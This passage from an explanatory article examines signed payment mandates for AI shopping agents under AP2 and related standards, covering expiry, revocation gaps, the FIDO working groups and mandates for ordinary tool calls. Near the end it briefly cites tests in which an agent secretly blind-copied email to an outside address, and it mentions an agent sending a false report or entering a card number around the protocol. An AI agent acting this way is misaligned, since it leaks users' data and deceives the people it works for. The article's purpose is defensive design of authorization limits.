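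The agent must also have no other way to pay. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a related standard for shopping through agents, a purchase must fail if the merchant and the agent's platform have agreed to use AP2 mandates and the agent tries to complete it without them. But according to the protocol's August version, mandates are used only if both the merchant and the platform support them. An agent that knows the user's card number could enter it on an ordinary website instead.

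In return for these risks, the user reads one mandate instead of a series of prompts, which should help because attention fades quickly. The agent can also accept offers that would expire before the user answered a prompt. AP2's examples are buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets close to the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The price limit is easy to enforce in both cases, but "close to the stage" can be enforced only if the mandate can list the right seats.

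Signing in advance makes most sense when the user can name the exact item and could afford to lose the maximum amount. For an expensive purchase, or one that is hard to describe, the user should approve the final basket. A maximum price also fits poorly with the EU's dynamic linking, which ties each approval to a specific amount. Mastercard doesn't claim that Verifiable Intent complies with EU payment rules.

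### Cancelling a mandate

A signed mandate remains valid until it expires, even if the user changes their mind. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. The flight mandate would last up to four days. Under Verifiable Intent, if a user cancelled a 30-day mandate after two days, purchases would still be possible for another 28 days.

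AP2 advises agent providers to let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't define a way to tell merchants and credential providers that a user has cancelled one. Deleting a mandate from the shopping app doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy and can still use the agent's key.

Users can most practically stop a mandate at the credential provider, because the agent needs a new payment token for each purchase. Merchants might still accept the mandate, but the agent couldn't pay them. The user has to contact every provider whose payment instruments the mandate allows and ask about any tokens already issued. Blocking the card might be faster, but it would also interrupt the user's other payments.

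### The FIDO Alliance's working groups

The FIDO Alliance divided its work on agents between two groups:

| Working group | Leadership at the April 2026 announcement | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Authentication | Chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI; vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta | Let users delegate actions to agents securely, and distinguish what the user did from what the agent did |
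| Payments | Chairs from Mastercard and Visa | Specify how agents pay within limits that the user controls, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent |

The involvement of OpenAI, Google and Amazon matters because some of AP2's rules, including the one against using a mandate twice, depend on the agent's software. Visa's role could help prevent each card network from developing its own format.

At the end of May 2026, the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* described both groups' specifications as still in development. It listed revocation among the goals for letting agents sign in on a user's behalf, which would address one of the gaps in AP2. In August, AP2's documentation still described the core specification as work to be continued at the FIDO Alliance. Companies that started building at that point had to use AP2 version 0.2 or Mastercard's draft version 0.1, either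 of which might differ from the eventual standard.

### Tool calls without an amount and a payee

AP2's designers expect that mandates could cover actions other than payments. Besozzi proposes something similar for ordinary tool calls. Before starting, the agent lists everything it intends to read, change, create or delete. The user approves the whole plan with one device-bound passkey, and a signed token then restricts the agent to that plan.

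This works only if software can tell whether an action belongs to the plan. For a payment, it can compare two numbers and look up the payee in a list. Other tool calls offer less to compare:

| Tool call | What software can easily compare | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Recipients, number of messages | Whether the text or an attachment reveals something confidential |
| Edit a file | Name and folder | What the new contents do when another program runs them |
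| Delete database records | Table, number of records | Whether anyone still needs them |
| Click in a browser | Position on the screen | What the button does |
| Run a shell command | Name of the program | What its scripts and downloads do |

An email mandate could have prevented the hidden blind copy in the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, because the outside address would not have been on its list of allowed recipients. The mandate wouldn't stop an agent from sending the boss a false report.

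As with payments, a narrower tool makes the limits easier to check. Suppose a tool can send only reminder letters based on three approved templates, and only to customers on a fixed list. A manager could sign permission to send at most 50 letters before Friday, and the mail server could check every part of that limit.
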